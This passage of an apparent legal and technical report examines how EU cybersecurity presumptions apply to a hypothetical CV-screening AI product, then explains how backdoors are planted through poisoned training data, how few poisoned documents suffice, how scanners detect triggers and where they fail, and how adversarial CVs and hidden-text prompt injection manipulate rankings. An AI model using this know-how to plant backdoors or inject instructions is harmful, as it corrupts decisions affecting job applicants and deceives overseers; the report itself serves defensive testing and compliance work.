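The newer route uses a manufacturer's declaration instead of a laboratory's certificate. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Article 42(3) of the AI Act, added by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, deems a high-risk system to comply with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if the system falls within the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act.

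Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out the conditions. All of them must hold:

- The product is within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act.
- The product fulfils the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes comply with the requirements in Part II of Annex I.
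- The EU declaration of conformity issued under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

The article opens by reserving the requirements on accuracy and robustness, so even a product that meets every condition gets no help with those.

Part I of the annex requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks and lists general properties such as secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and protection of the confidentiality and integrity of data. Part II covers what happens after a vulnerability is found, including how the manufacturer fixes it and informs users. Neither part was written specifically for machine learning.

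One might therefore fear that a vendor could satisfy general product requirements with a good login, encrypted storage and prompt updates, and that the law would then treat its model as resistant to poisoning and adversarial examples even though nobody had tested the model against them. Some summaries of the law make this look like the intended result. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), using recruiting software as an example, concludes that if the software meets the Cyber Resilience Act's basic requirements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15. The firm leaves out the condition about the declaration.

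The usual reply relies on recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act (reproduced by Springlex), under which the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should take account of attempts to alter its behaviour, "including AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Since the requirements in Part I depend on the risks, a manufacturer who identified poisoning as a risk would have to address it. The general requirement to protect the integrity of data could then extend to the training data and the weights.

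This reply helps but is insufficient on its own, because recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties. A manufacturer could also take an attack into account by writing a paragraph that calls it unlikely, without running any tests.

The fourth condition is a better answer to the concern about a gap, because it is part of the binding text and refers directly to Article 15. A vendor that has secured only the login and the storage has not reached the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so it does not meet the conditions and cannot use the presumption. On its wording, the text does not let general product requirements replace the AI-specific ones. The vendor still has to do the substantive work, and the route mainly saves it from proving the same thing in two sets of documents.

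The gap could still arise in practice, because Article 12 does not specify what evidence the declaration of conformity must contain. The declaration is usually a page or two in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product and names the standards it followed, which makes it an odd place to "demonstrate" resistance to attack. A careless vendor might add one sentence about Article 15 and consider the condition met. The more sensible interpretation is that the declaration must rest on evidence in the technical documentation, such as the attacks tried and their results.

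Official guidance could settle this. In its November 2025 proposal for the amendment, the Commission listed guidelines it planned to write, including some on how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act interact. The proposal is available through IPEX, a platform on which EU parliaments exchange documents.

### How the amendment got its wording

In a report of March 2026, European Parliament committees proposed a new rule linking the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission's proposal had contained no such rule. Under the committees' amendment, a system that fulfilled the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act would be "presumed" to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that the declaration of conformity, or parts of it, covered those requirements. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises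 this as a presumption for "overlapping elements", a phrase that does not appear in the amendment. Parliament adopted its amendments that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

Negotiators then compared the institutions' positions in a four-column table, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the version of 8 May, the Commission and Council columns are empty for this provision. In the draft agreement column, "deemed" replaces "presumed", and a reference to the conditions in Article 12(1) replaces "in so far as". The table includes no explanation for the change. The European Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June in place of its March amendments, and that text took effect on 27 July.

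The final version drops the express limit, which looks more generous to vendors when read alone, but the reference to Article 12(1) appears to make the presumption all or nothing. A vendor gets the presumption for all the cybersecurity requirements if its declaration demonstrates the full level of protection. If the declaration covers only some of the requirements, the vendor has not met the fourth condition and gets no presumption. Under Parliament's version, a declaration that covered half of the requirements would have given a presumption for that half.

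Recital 19 of the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, makes this less clear. It describes the rule with the old limit of "in so far as" and adds that "the interplay between the two instruments should not be affected". Its stated purpose is to make an existing rule more visible. A court that gave weight to the recital might therefore allow a partial benefit, but would have little reason to let a general declaration excuse a vendor from addressing attacks on its model.

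It is also unclear how much the change from "presumed" to "deemed" matters. A presumption can normally be rebutted by proof to the contrary, while something deemed true usually remains true in law as long as its conditions are met. But the European Parliament's March amendments used "presumed" in the article and "deemed" in the matching recital, which suggests that the drafters did not distinguish sharply between the two words.

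### Who checks

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system before its first sale. For some systems this is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The vendor, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
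| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III | The vendor |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the law for that product requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |

The CV-screening product belongs in the second row. The vendor examines its own technical documentation and quality management and then declares that the system complies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms in its recitals that biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III for which notified bodies currently have a role.

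For products in the third row, the 2026 amendment temporarily lets notified bodies already approved under the product laws also assess the AI requirements, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. According to EUR-Lex, a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

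Under Article 12(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the assessment required by the AI Act usually also covers the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements. Article 12(3) makes an exception for certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical. For the cybersecurity requirements, these products go through the Cyber Resilience Act's own, often stricter, procedure, even where the AI Act would let the vendor assess itself. The lists of important and critical products include operating systems, password managers and firewalls, but not recruiting software.

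The vendor of the CV-screening product would therefore write the declaration, decide that it demonstrates the level required by Article 15, and claim the benefit of Article 42(3), all without an outside assessor. The vendor's EUCC certificate involved independent checks, but none covered the claim about the model.

Once a product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it, demand documents and order the vendor to correct or withdraw it. The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for certain systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. The CV vendor downloaded its model from someone else, so it would normally answer to a national authority.

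### How a presumption can fail

Neither paragraph of Article 42 sets out a procedure for overturning a presumption. An authority that doubts a vendor's claim would probably start by checking whether the vendor met the conditions for the presumption, since this doesn't require attacking the model. For a claim under Article 42(2), it could ask for the Official Journal reference, compare the certificate with Article 15(5), and check whether the certified version is the one the vendor sells. For one under Article 42(3), it could ask for the declaration and the evidence behind it. If the evidence contains nothing on data poisoning and no good reason for the omission, the authority could conclude that the vendor never met the fourth condition.

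The authority could also test the product. Where compliance is presumed in the strict sense, results that show a clear failure to meet Article 15 should be enough to rebut that presumption. Where the law "deems" a system compliant, the authority would use the same results to argue that the declaration was wrong and the conditions did not hold. One attack that succeeded by chance would not be enough, but a test in which white text reliably moved weak applicants to the top of the ranking would be strong evidence.

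A vendor whose product has no presumption of conformity can still show compliance with Article 15 directly, through its own documentation and tests. It may later be able to gain a presumption by following a harmonised standard, but the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, is still a draft.

### When each duty applies

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

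| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, including the presumptions in Article 42 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for recruitment and the other uses in Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in products under EU safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

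The law firm COBALT confirms that recruitment systems are in the December 2027 group. The presumptions are therefore already law, but the duty they would satisfy does not yet apply. For nine days in December 2027, Article 15 will apply to new recruitment products but the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements will not.

The exemption for older products matters more. The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, and they will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, the date of the first sale counts for the whole type and model. If the CV vendor lawfully sells one copy before the rules apply, it can go on selling identical copies later without meeting Article 15. An employer that buys the product in 2029 could therefore receive a high-risk system that has never had to meet the article's cybersecurity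 requirement. A newly fine-tuned model would end the exemption only if it changed the system's design significantly.

Vendors and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. This deadline would apply to a city council that uses the product to screen applicants.

### What the CV vendor can claim

In December 2026, the vendor has no duty under Article 15 yet, so there is no compliance to presume. Once the duty applies, the vendor's EUCC certificate could support at most the narrow presumption about intruders, and only if the scheme meets the Official Journal condition.

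The Cyber Resilience Act could help the vendor more. It covers products such as software that employers install on networked servers. To use Article 42(3), the vendor would need to adequately address each of the attacks in Article 15(5), including attacks through the base model. That model's publisher may hold some of the evidence for this. The amended AI Act on EUR-Lex requires vendors and their suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the vendor needs, and the exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. A vendor that only downloaded the weights may struggle to get such an agreement.

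An employer can ask the vendor for the Official Journal reference for any scheme it relies on, the evidence behind any statement about Article 15 in its declaration, and the date it first sold this version. That date shows whether the vendor will have to meet Article 15. If the vendor doesn't have to, the employer can still make resistance to these attacks a condition of the contract.

Even a valid presumption concerns the vendor's compliance and does not relieve the employer of its own duties. Nolte and colleagues note that these duties include taking technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions.

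Other jurisdictions attach legal effects to certificates and standards, but mostly for narrower purposes. US federal agencies must use validated cryptographic modules when they encrypt sensitive information, so some government sales require a FIPS 140-3 validation. In Ohio, a business whose security programme follows a recognised framework has a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach. The United Kingdom's approach is closer to the EU's. Its product security rules treat makers of consumer connected devices as meeting certain requirements, on matters such as passwords and vulnerability reporting, if they follow specified parts of a European standard. Those requirements would not apply to recruiting software sold to employers.

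## Checking for poisoned training data and backdoored models

Data poisoning and model poisoning come first in Article 15's list of attacks specific to AI. An employer has little chance of noticing either, because both happen before the employer installs the product and a backdoored model scores ordinary CVs normally. Checking for them therefore depends on records of where the data and base model came from, and on tests that try to trigger hidden behaviour.

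### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes the most common method, which works like Gu and colleagues' image patch but uses a trigger such as a particular word instead. In the CV vendor's data, the label is the recruiter's decision, so a poisoned example could be a weak application that contains the phrase "keen amateur beekeeper" and is labelled "invite".

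When the training program reaches the beekeeper's application, the model predicts a rejection but the label is "invite", so the program adjusts the parameters to make an invitation more likely for that text. Some of the adjustment makes the model favor the applicant's school or previous jobs, but these differ between poisoned examples, and thousands of clean examples correct the mistake. The phrase is the same in every poisoned example, and no clean example pairs it with a rejection, so its effect on the model accumulates. The finished model judges most CVs on their content but invites anyone who uses the phrase.

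The attacker wants a high attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and high clean accuracy, meaning good performance on inputs without it. High clean accuracy hides the backdoor, because a vendor who tests the model on ordinary CVs will see nothing wrong.

Researchers have begun to study how a trigger affects processing inside a model. A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and uses a mechanism called attention to compute how strongly each token should influence the others. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a trigger's tokens have strong links to one another and weak links to the rest of the prompt, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The trigger also narrows the range of likely outputs, in some cases almost to a single response. Testers may not need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger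 is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

### Three ways into the product

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that "poisoning" is too vague on its own, because attackers can poison very different things. The CV-screening product has three entry points.

Poisoned examples can enter a model's training set through scraped or purchased data, among other routes. Smith and Ingram point out that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labelling their own is expensive. In the CV vendor's fine-tuning data, applicants wrote the text and recruiters made the decisions. An outsider would therefore have to submit applications that contain the trigger and are strong enough for recruiters to accept anyway. A data supplier or a dishonest employee could change the recorded decisions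 directly.

The downloaded base model is another possible source of a backdoor. Its publisher controlled the whole training process and could also have edited the parameters directly. Vendors often convert a model to store its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which this conversion itself activated the hidden behaviour. Testing the original file would not reveal such a backdoor.

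The last is data that the product retrieves in use, such as the selection criteria in the document store. For example, someone with editing rights could add to the criteria a qualification that only one applicant holds. Retrieved data does not change the parameters, so a planted document affects the ranking only while the product retrieves it, and deleting it ends the effect. A retrieved document can also contain hostile instructions, which the next section covers.

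Conventional evaluation helps with all three, but only up to a point:

| Entry point | What conventional evaluation can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped or purchased data | Weak access control; no record of versions and changes | A poisoned example that arrived by the normal route |
| Downloaded base model | A file that someone altered after release; a format that can run code | Hostile behaviour that the publisher, or a supplier of its data, trained in |
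| Data retrieved in use | Excessive editing rights; missing logs | A misleading document from an authorised editor |

A valid digital signature on the base model proves that the file is the one the publisher released. The signature is still valid if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data or is itself the attacker, so it doesn't show that the model is safe.

### How few documents an attacker needs

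In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the backdoors they studied required a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, not a fixed percentage of the training data. Researchers used to express poisoning as a percentage, which made large models seem fairly safe because even 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could plant.

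Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

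The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, by 50. Using 100 poisoned documents was not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but attacking it took no more poisoned documents.

In two further sets of experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. In one, the researchers continued training a partly trained open model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned two chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the result held even when they increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The models still behaved normally on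 prompts with a similar but incorrect trigger, so a tester who tried a phrase close to the right one could have missed the backdoor.

The study has limits that matter to the CV vendor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours, and a slight bias towards certain applicants might take more examples to teach. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that larger models needed more poisoned samples to reliably learn composite backdoors, which require two triggers at once. The finding that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as models grow is therefore well supported for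 simple triggers in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and less certain beyond that.

### What this means for inspection by sampling

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% (about one token in 620,000) of the 260 billion used for the largest model.

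Suppose a clean document has 1,000 tokens on average. The largest model's training set would then contain about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million would be poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. For a 95% chance, the inspector would need to read about 3 million, which is roughly three times the total number of documents divided by the number of poisoned ones. Nobody can check pre-training data this way, even if the publisher makes it available.

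Fine-tuning data is easier to check. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. If an attacker had planted 100 applications among the 20,000 in the CV vendor's files, the same rule gives a sample of about 600, which one person could read in a few weeks.

The sample would contain about three poisoned applications on average, and the reader might not recognise them, because one beekeeper getting an interview is not unusual. The pattern is visible only across the whole set. A program would be more likely to find it by listing phrases that many applications share and comparing the decisions on those applications with the decisions on similar ones that lack the phrases. This would work less well if the trigger were a writing style or a topic.

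### Provenance audits and deliberate poisoning

A provenance audit establishes who supplied each dataset and model, when they supplied it, and who could have changed it since. For the base model, the auditor would also ask what data the publisher used and who did the later training.

Such an audit includes checksums, but *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) explains that their usefulness depends on how the buyer confirmed the expected value. If an attacker supplies both a malicious model and its checksum, the two will match. Even a properly authenticated checksum does not show that a model behaves well. An audit can reduce the number of people who could have planted a backdoor and make one easier to trace later, but it cannot show that nobody planted one.

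*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a multi-year US intelligence research programme that no single organisation can realistically vet all its outside data and models. It recommends that a dedicated team or a certification body test models before they are put to critical use.

In a deliberate poisoning trial, testers plant a backdoor themselves. They copy the fine-tuning data, add a known number of poisoned examples, retrain the model, and measure its clean accuracy and attack success rate. The CV vendor could repeat this with different numbers of poisoned examples to learn how few planted applications would corrupt its ranking. It could also have staff run the usual data checks on the poisoned copy, without telling them what to look for, to see whether they notice the poisoned examples.

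Such a trial is mainly useful for showing how well the other tests work on this product, because published detection rates come from other models and kinds of backdoor. It cannot reveal a backdoor that is already in the model. Trials are affordable for fine-tuning but not for pre-training, which the vendor cannot repeat.

### Searching for triggers

A scanner tries to find a backdoor in a finished model without knowing the trigger. The most successful one in the TrojAI programme was BAIT, which searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, training links its words so strongly that the first word tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response to ordinary prompts, and flags the model if the same continuation keeps appearing.

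Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft have a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and collects the output under 510 different settings. The output often includes fragments of the poisoned data. The scanner picks out recurring strings, ranks them by the signs of a trigger described above (unusual attention, narrower output and a change from normal behaviour), and tests the ten highest-ranked candidates.

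Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, combines several methods, including a search for candidate triggers and an examination of the weights.

| Scanner | Tested on | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT, in Reese and colleagues | 125 language models, about half with backdoors | ROC-AUC of 0.98 (other methods averaged 0.61) | Included in the ROC-AUC |
| Microsoft's scanner, in Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 models with a fixed response | 36 (88%) | None in 13 clean models |
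| Same scanner | 6 models that write insecure code after a trigger | 5 | No separate figure |
| Neural Sentinel, in Tanveer | 5 backdoored and 17 clean models | 4 rated "backdoored", 1 "suspicious" | All 17 clean models rated "suspicious" |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

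These results are encouraging for fixed responses, but the samples are small. Microsoft tested only 13 clean models, so its result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Neural Sentinel did not clear any clean models, so a buyer could use it to decide which models to investigate but not which to accept.

Results also vary with who does the testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and their own scanner on backdoored models they had prepared from three model families. BAIT found 43%, 77% and 92% of the backdoored models in the three families, and their scanner found 67%, 83% and 100%. They were testing a competitor, but the gap between BAIT's original score and these figures is a good reason for a laboratory to run its own trials.

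The CV-screening product would be a hard case for BAIT. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the method does not apply when a backdoor's output depends on the input. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT produces both false alarms and misses on models that write code, because code is so structured. The CV model's output is also structured, always a score and a short summary, so repeated wording would be normal. A score of nine out of ten would also look normal, whether a good CV or a backdoor produced it.

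Microsoft's scanner would need some adaptation. It can search for triggers without information about the attacker's goal, but its final step requires a way to measure the change in behaviour. The researchers built one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. A laboratory would have to add a third for whether a candidate phrase raises the scores of a set of test CVs. The scanner also depends on memorised examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor that responds to a topic and an attitude instead of a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

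Backdoors that work only some of the time can be even harder to detect. The TrojAI evaluators tested the four best detectors from a round on language models, all with perfect scores, on 12 models in which every backdoor succeeded less than 95% of the time. In the worst case, performance fell to roughly that of random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, the median drop was less than 0.05. An attacker who can submit many applications may be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time.

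A scanner may also find triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. If past recruiters favoured members of a certain rowing club, the CV model may have learned to score CVs higher when they mention the club. An applicant could exploit this just like a planted trigger, so the vendor should fix it either way.

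### Looking inside the model

The internal check that takes the least compute looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. Reese and colleagues found that this works best on small models when known clean and backdoored models are available for comparison, and much less well on large models.

Other methods examine activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing text. These methods work very well if testers already know the trigger. In one TrojAI study, simple classifiers trained on activations detected backdoor behaviour with a median ROC-AUC of 0.993, usually from about the fourth of 32 layers onwards. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of prompts with and without a known trigger, but it also reports that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response.

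A laboratory that checks a downloaded model for backdoors doesn't know what would trigger one. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the tester knows the harmful behaviour and looks for the kind of situation that triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues assume less. They train a second model, which they believe to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the second model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The testers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and examine those where the activations differ most.

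The researchers measured how close to the top of the list the relevant prompts came, on a scale from 0 to 1. For eight backdoors, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. They could not train a backdoored model to evade the method without weakening the backdoor. The method produces a list of prompts for a person to investigate, but does not determine whether the model is backdoored. It works only if the test prompts include something close to the trigger, so for the CV-screening product they should be mostly CVs.

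### What the undetectable-backdoor theorem means for a laboratory

There is a mathematical limit to what testing can establish, although better scanners may find more backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train a classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any input very slightly so that the classifier gives whatever answer the firm wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient test's running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem.

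Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two main results, which differ in what the tester can see.

If the tester can only send queries, the firm can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. It adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the fine details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount. Nobody can forge the signature without the key, so no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Someone who reads the model's parameters could still find the check.

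If the tester can see everything, including the parameters and the training data, the proof covers models built on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. Both are simple models that start from randomly drawn numbers. The dishonest firm follows the correct training procedure on the correct data but draws those numbers from a rigged source that looks random. To detect this, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to lattice problems. For the single-layer network, it is sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint hidden pattern in noisy data.

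A laboratory that can only query a model from an untrusted source therefore cannot certify that the model has no backdoor, however many queries it sends. Access to the parameters helps but may not be enough. The second proof does not cover large language models trained in the usual way, so a backdoor in the CV vendor's base model might be detectable, but no one has proved that all backdoors in such models are.

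Scanning can still be useful, because the theorem shows only that undetectable backdoors can exist, and most attackers may use cruder ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot hide a backdoor this well. If training can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this.

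Kaneko's result covers reconstructing a trigger rule from known examples, which a laboratory usually does not have until after an incident. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or rig the random numbers, which the publisher of a base model could do.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that do not depend on detection. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the firm ran the agreed procedure. This might work for the CV vendor's own fine-tuning, but not for a base model that someone else has already trained. Adding random noise to inputs can disrupt a backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration, but this is hard to do with the text of a CV. Further training is also unreliable, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

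### The check for the CV-screening product

The vendor, or a laboratory with access to its files, could check the base model and the fine-tuning data in this order:

1. Confirm the base model's checksum against a value that the publisher has signed or provided separately. Record every later conversion, and run the remaining tests on the version that employers will install as well as on the original.
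2. Ask the publisher what data it used and who carried out the later training. Note any questions it cannot or will not answer.
3. Trace each batch of past applications to the employer that supplied it, and list everyone who could have changed the text or the decisions.
4. Search the whole fine-tuning set for near-duplicates and for shared phrases that go with unexpectedly favourable or unfavourable decisions. Then read a random sample, whose size depends on the smallest number of planted applications that the vendor wants to catch.
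5. Plant backdoors in copies of the data, using a fixed phrase in some and a writing style or topic in others. Vary the number of planted applications, retrain, and record how many it takes to change the ranking.
6. Run the scanners on the product's model, on the deliberately backdoored copies, and on several clean copies, without telling the testers which is which. Measure whether candidate triggers move a fixed set of CVs up or down the ranking.
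7. If a trustworthy model from another source is available, compare its activations with those of the product's model on a large set of varied CVs, and investigate the biggest differences.

The original base model also needs a general scan. Anyone who poisoned a popular model was probably not targeting this product, so the backdoor might produce gibberish or a fixed sentence when someone uses the trigger and not affect the ranking before then.

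The results from the planted copies show how far to trust a clean scan. If the scanners found nine out of ten planted phrases but only two out of ten planted writing styles, a clean scan is fairly good evidence against a backdoor triggered by a phrase but almost none against one triggered by a writing style. The laboratory should report both detection rates and describe the backdoors it planted, and it should not state that the model contains no backdoor.

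## Testing against adversarial inputs and prompt injection

An applicant can try to rig the ranking without touching the training data or the base model, because the product reads whatever the applicant sends. The applicant can word the CV so that the model misjudges it (an adversarial example) or put instructions in it (prompt injection). A tester has to try both, and they require different skills.

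### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Suppose a classifier labels photographs of road signs. It turns the pixel values into a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. During training, a program calculated how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker with a copy of the finished classifier runs the same calculation on the picture instead. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker moves each pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the error. In the simplest version the altered picture is

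x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where x is the original picture, y its correct label, L the error, ∇ₓL the rate at which the error changes with each pixel value, and ε the largest change the attacker allows. Projected gradient descent, a stronger version, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls any pixel that has gone too far back within the limit.

The method works because small changes add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an invisible change to each value shifts a score by one ten-thousandth, and all the shifts point the same way, the score moves by about 15. Random noise of the same size does little, because its shifts mostly cancel. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes how researchers have made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and how a printed sticker on an object can also fool a classifier.

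With text, the calculation only gives the attacker candidate word swaps, which the attacker then has to try. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that one well-known method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a string of 20 tokens. They add that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

An easier method for an applicant is to have another language model propose rewordings of the CV, keeping those that raise the score on the public base model. The finished CV might contain no instructions or false statements, so a filter for suspicious text would have nothing to flag.

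### Instructions and data in one stream

The vendor's instructions and the CV reach the model in one stream, so developers usually put markers between them. But the markers are tokens too, and they influence the model only because of the examples it was trained on. A sentence in the CV that resembles an instruction may therefore affect the model much as a real instruction would.

The NIST taxonomy compares prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect a similar fix. One of his examples of prompt injection is hidden text in a CV that a recruitment system reads.

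Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The programmer sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database works out the command's structure before it inserts the text a visitor typed into the web form. The database treats that text only as a value, so it can't change the command's structure. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the code, without trying any attacks.

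A language model has no equivalent of the slot. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking untrusted text, or training a model to put trusted instructions first, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but for a language model David C advises them to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to consider whether a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should use a language model at all.

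### What a conventional penetration test finds

In a penetration test, testers attack a running system with the owner's permission and report the flaws they exploit. A good team would find several things in the CV-screening product that make prompt injection more harmful.

The service that runs the model might have excess permissions, such as the ability to change other applicants' records when it only needs to return a score. The web page might display the model's summary without filtering it, so that if a CV makes the model write a script, the script runs in the recruiter's browser. The vendor might also have failed to isolate the model, leaving it with internet access or putting several CVs into the same prompt, where one applicant's text could affect another's score. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that text which is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in a system that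 can write to a database. Testers know how to look for all three faults, and programmers know how to fix them.

The same team could easily miss the manipulated ranking. A penetration tester normally shows that a flaw exists by exploiting it once, but a trick in a CV may work once and fail the next time because many models choose their words partly at random. Lempinen and colleagues therefore argue that a single run is not enough to judge a model's security. Blocking one attack is also little evidence that the system will block the next. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

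Testers must also decide what counts as a flaw. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) draw on earlier work to argue that something is an attack on a language model only in relation to what the application's builder intended. The CV vendor's security target does not specify how the scores are intended to behave, so a tester working from it might record a successful manipulation as odd behavior rather than a flaw.

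Derczynski and colleagues built garak, an automated tool that probes models for weaknesses much as network scanners search for open services. It sends a model up to thousands of prepared attacks, including some written in invisible characters, and uses keyword searches and classifiers to judge the replies. They acknowledge that a fixed list of attacks makes an audit brittle and covers only part of what a model might receive, and they added a module that generates new attacks based on the model's answers. A laboratory could run such a scanner in its first week and learn from any failures, though a pass would be weak evidence that the model resists attacks.

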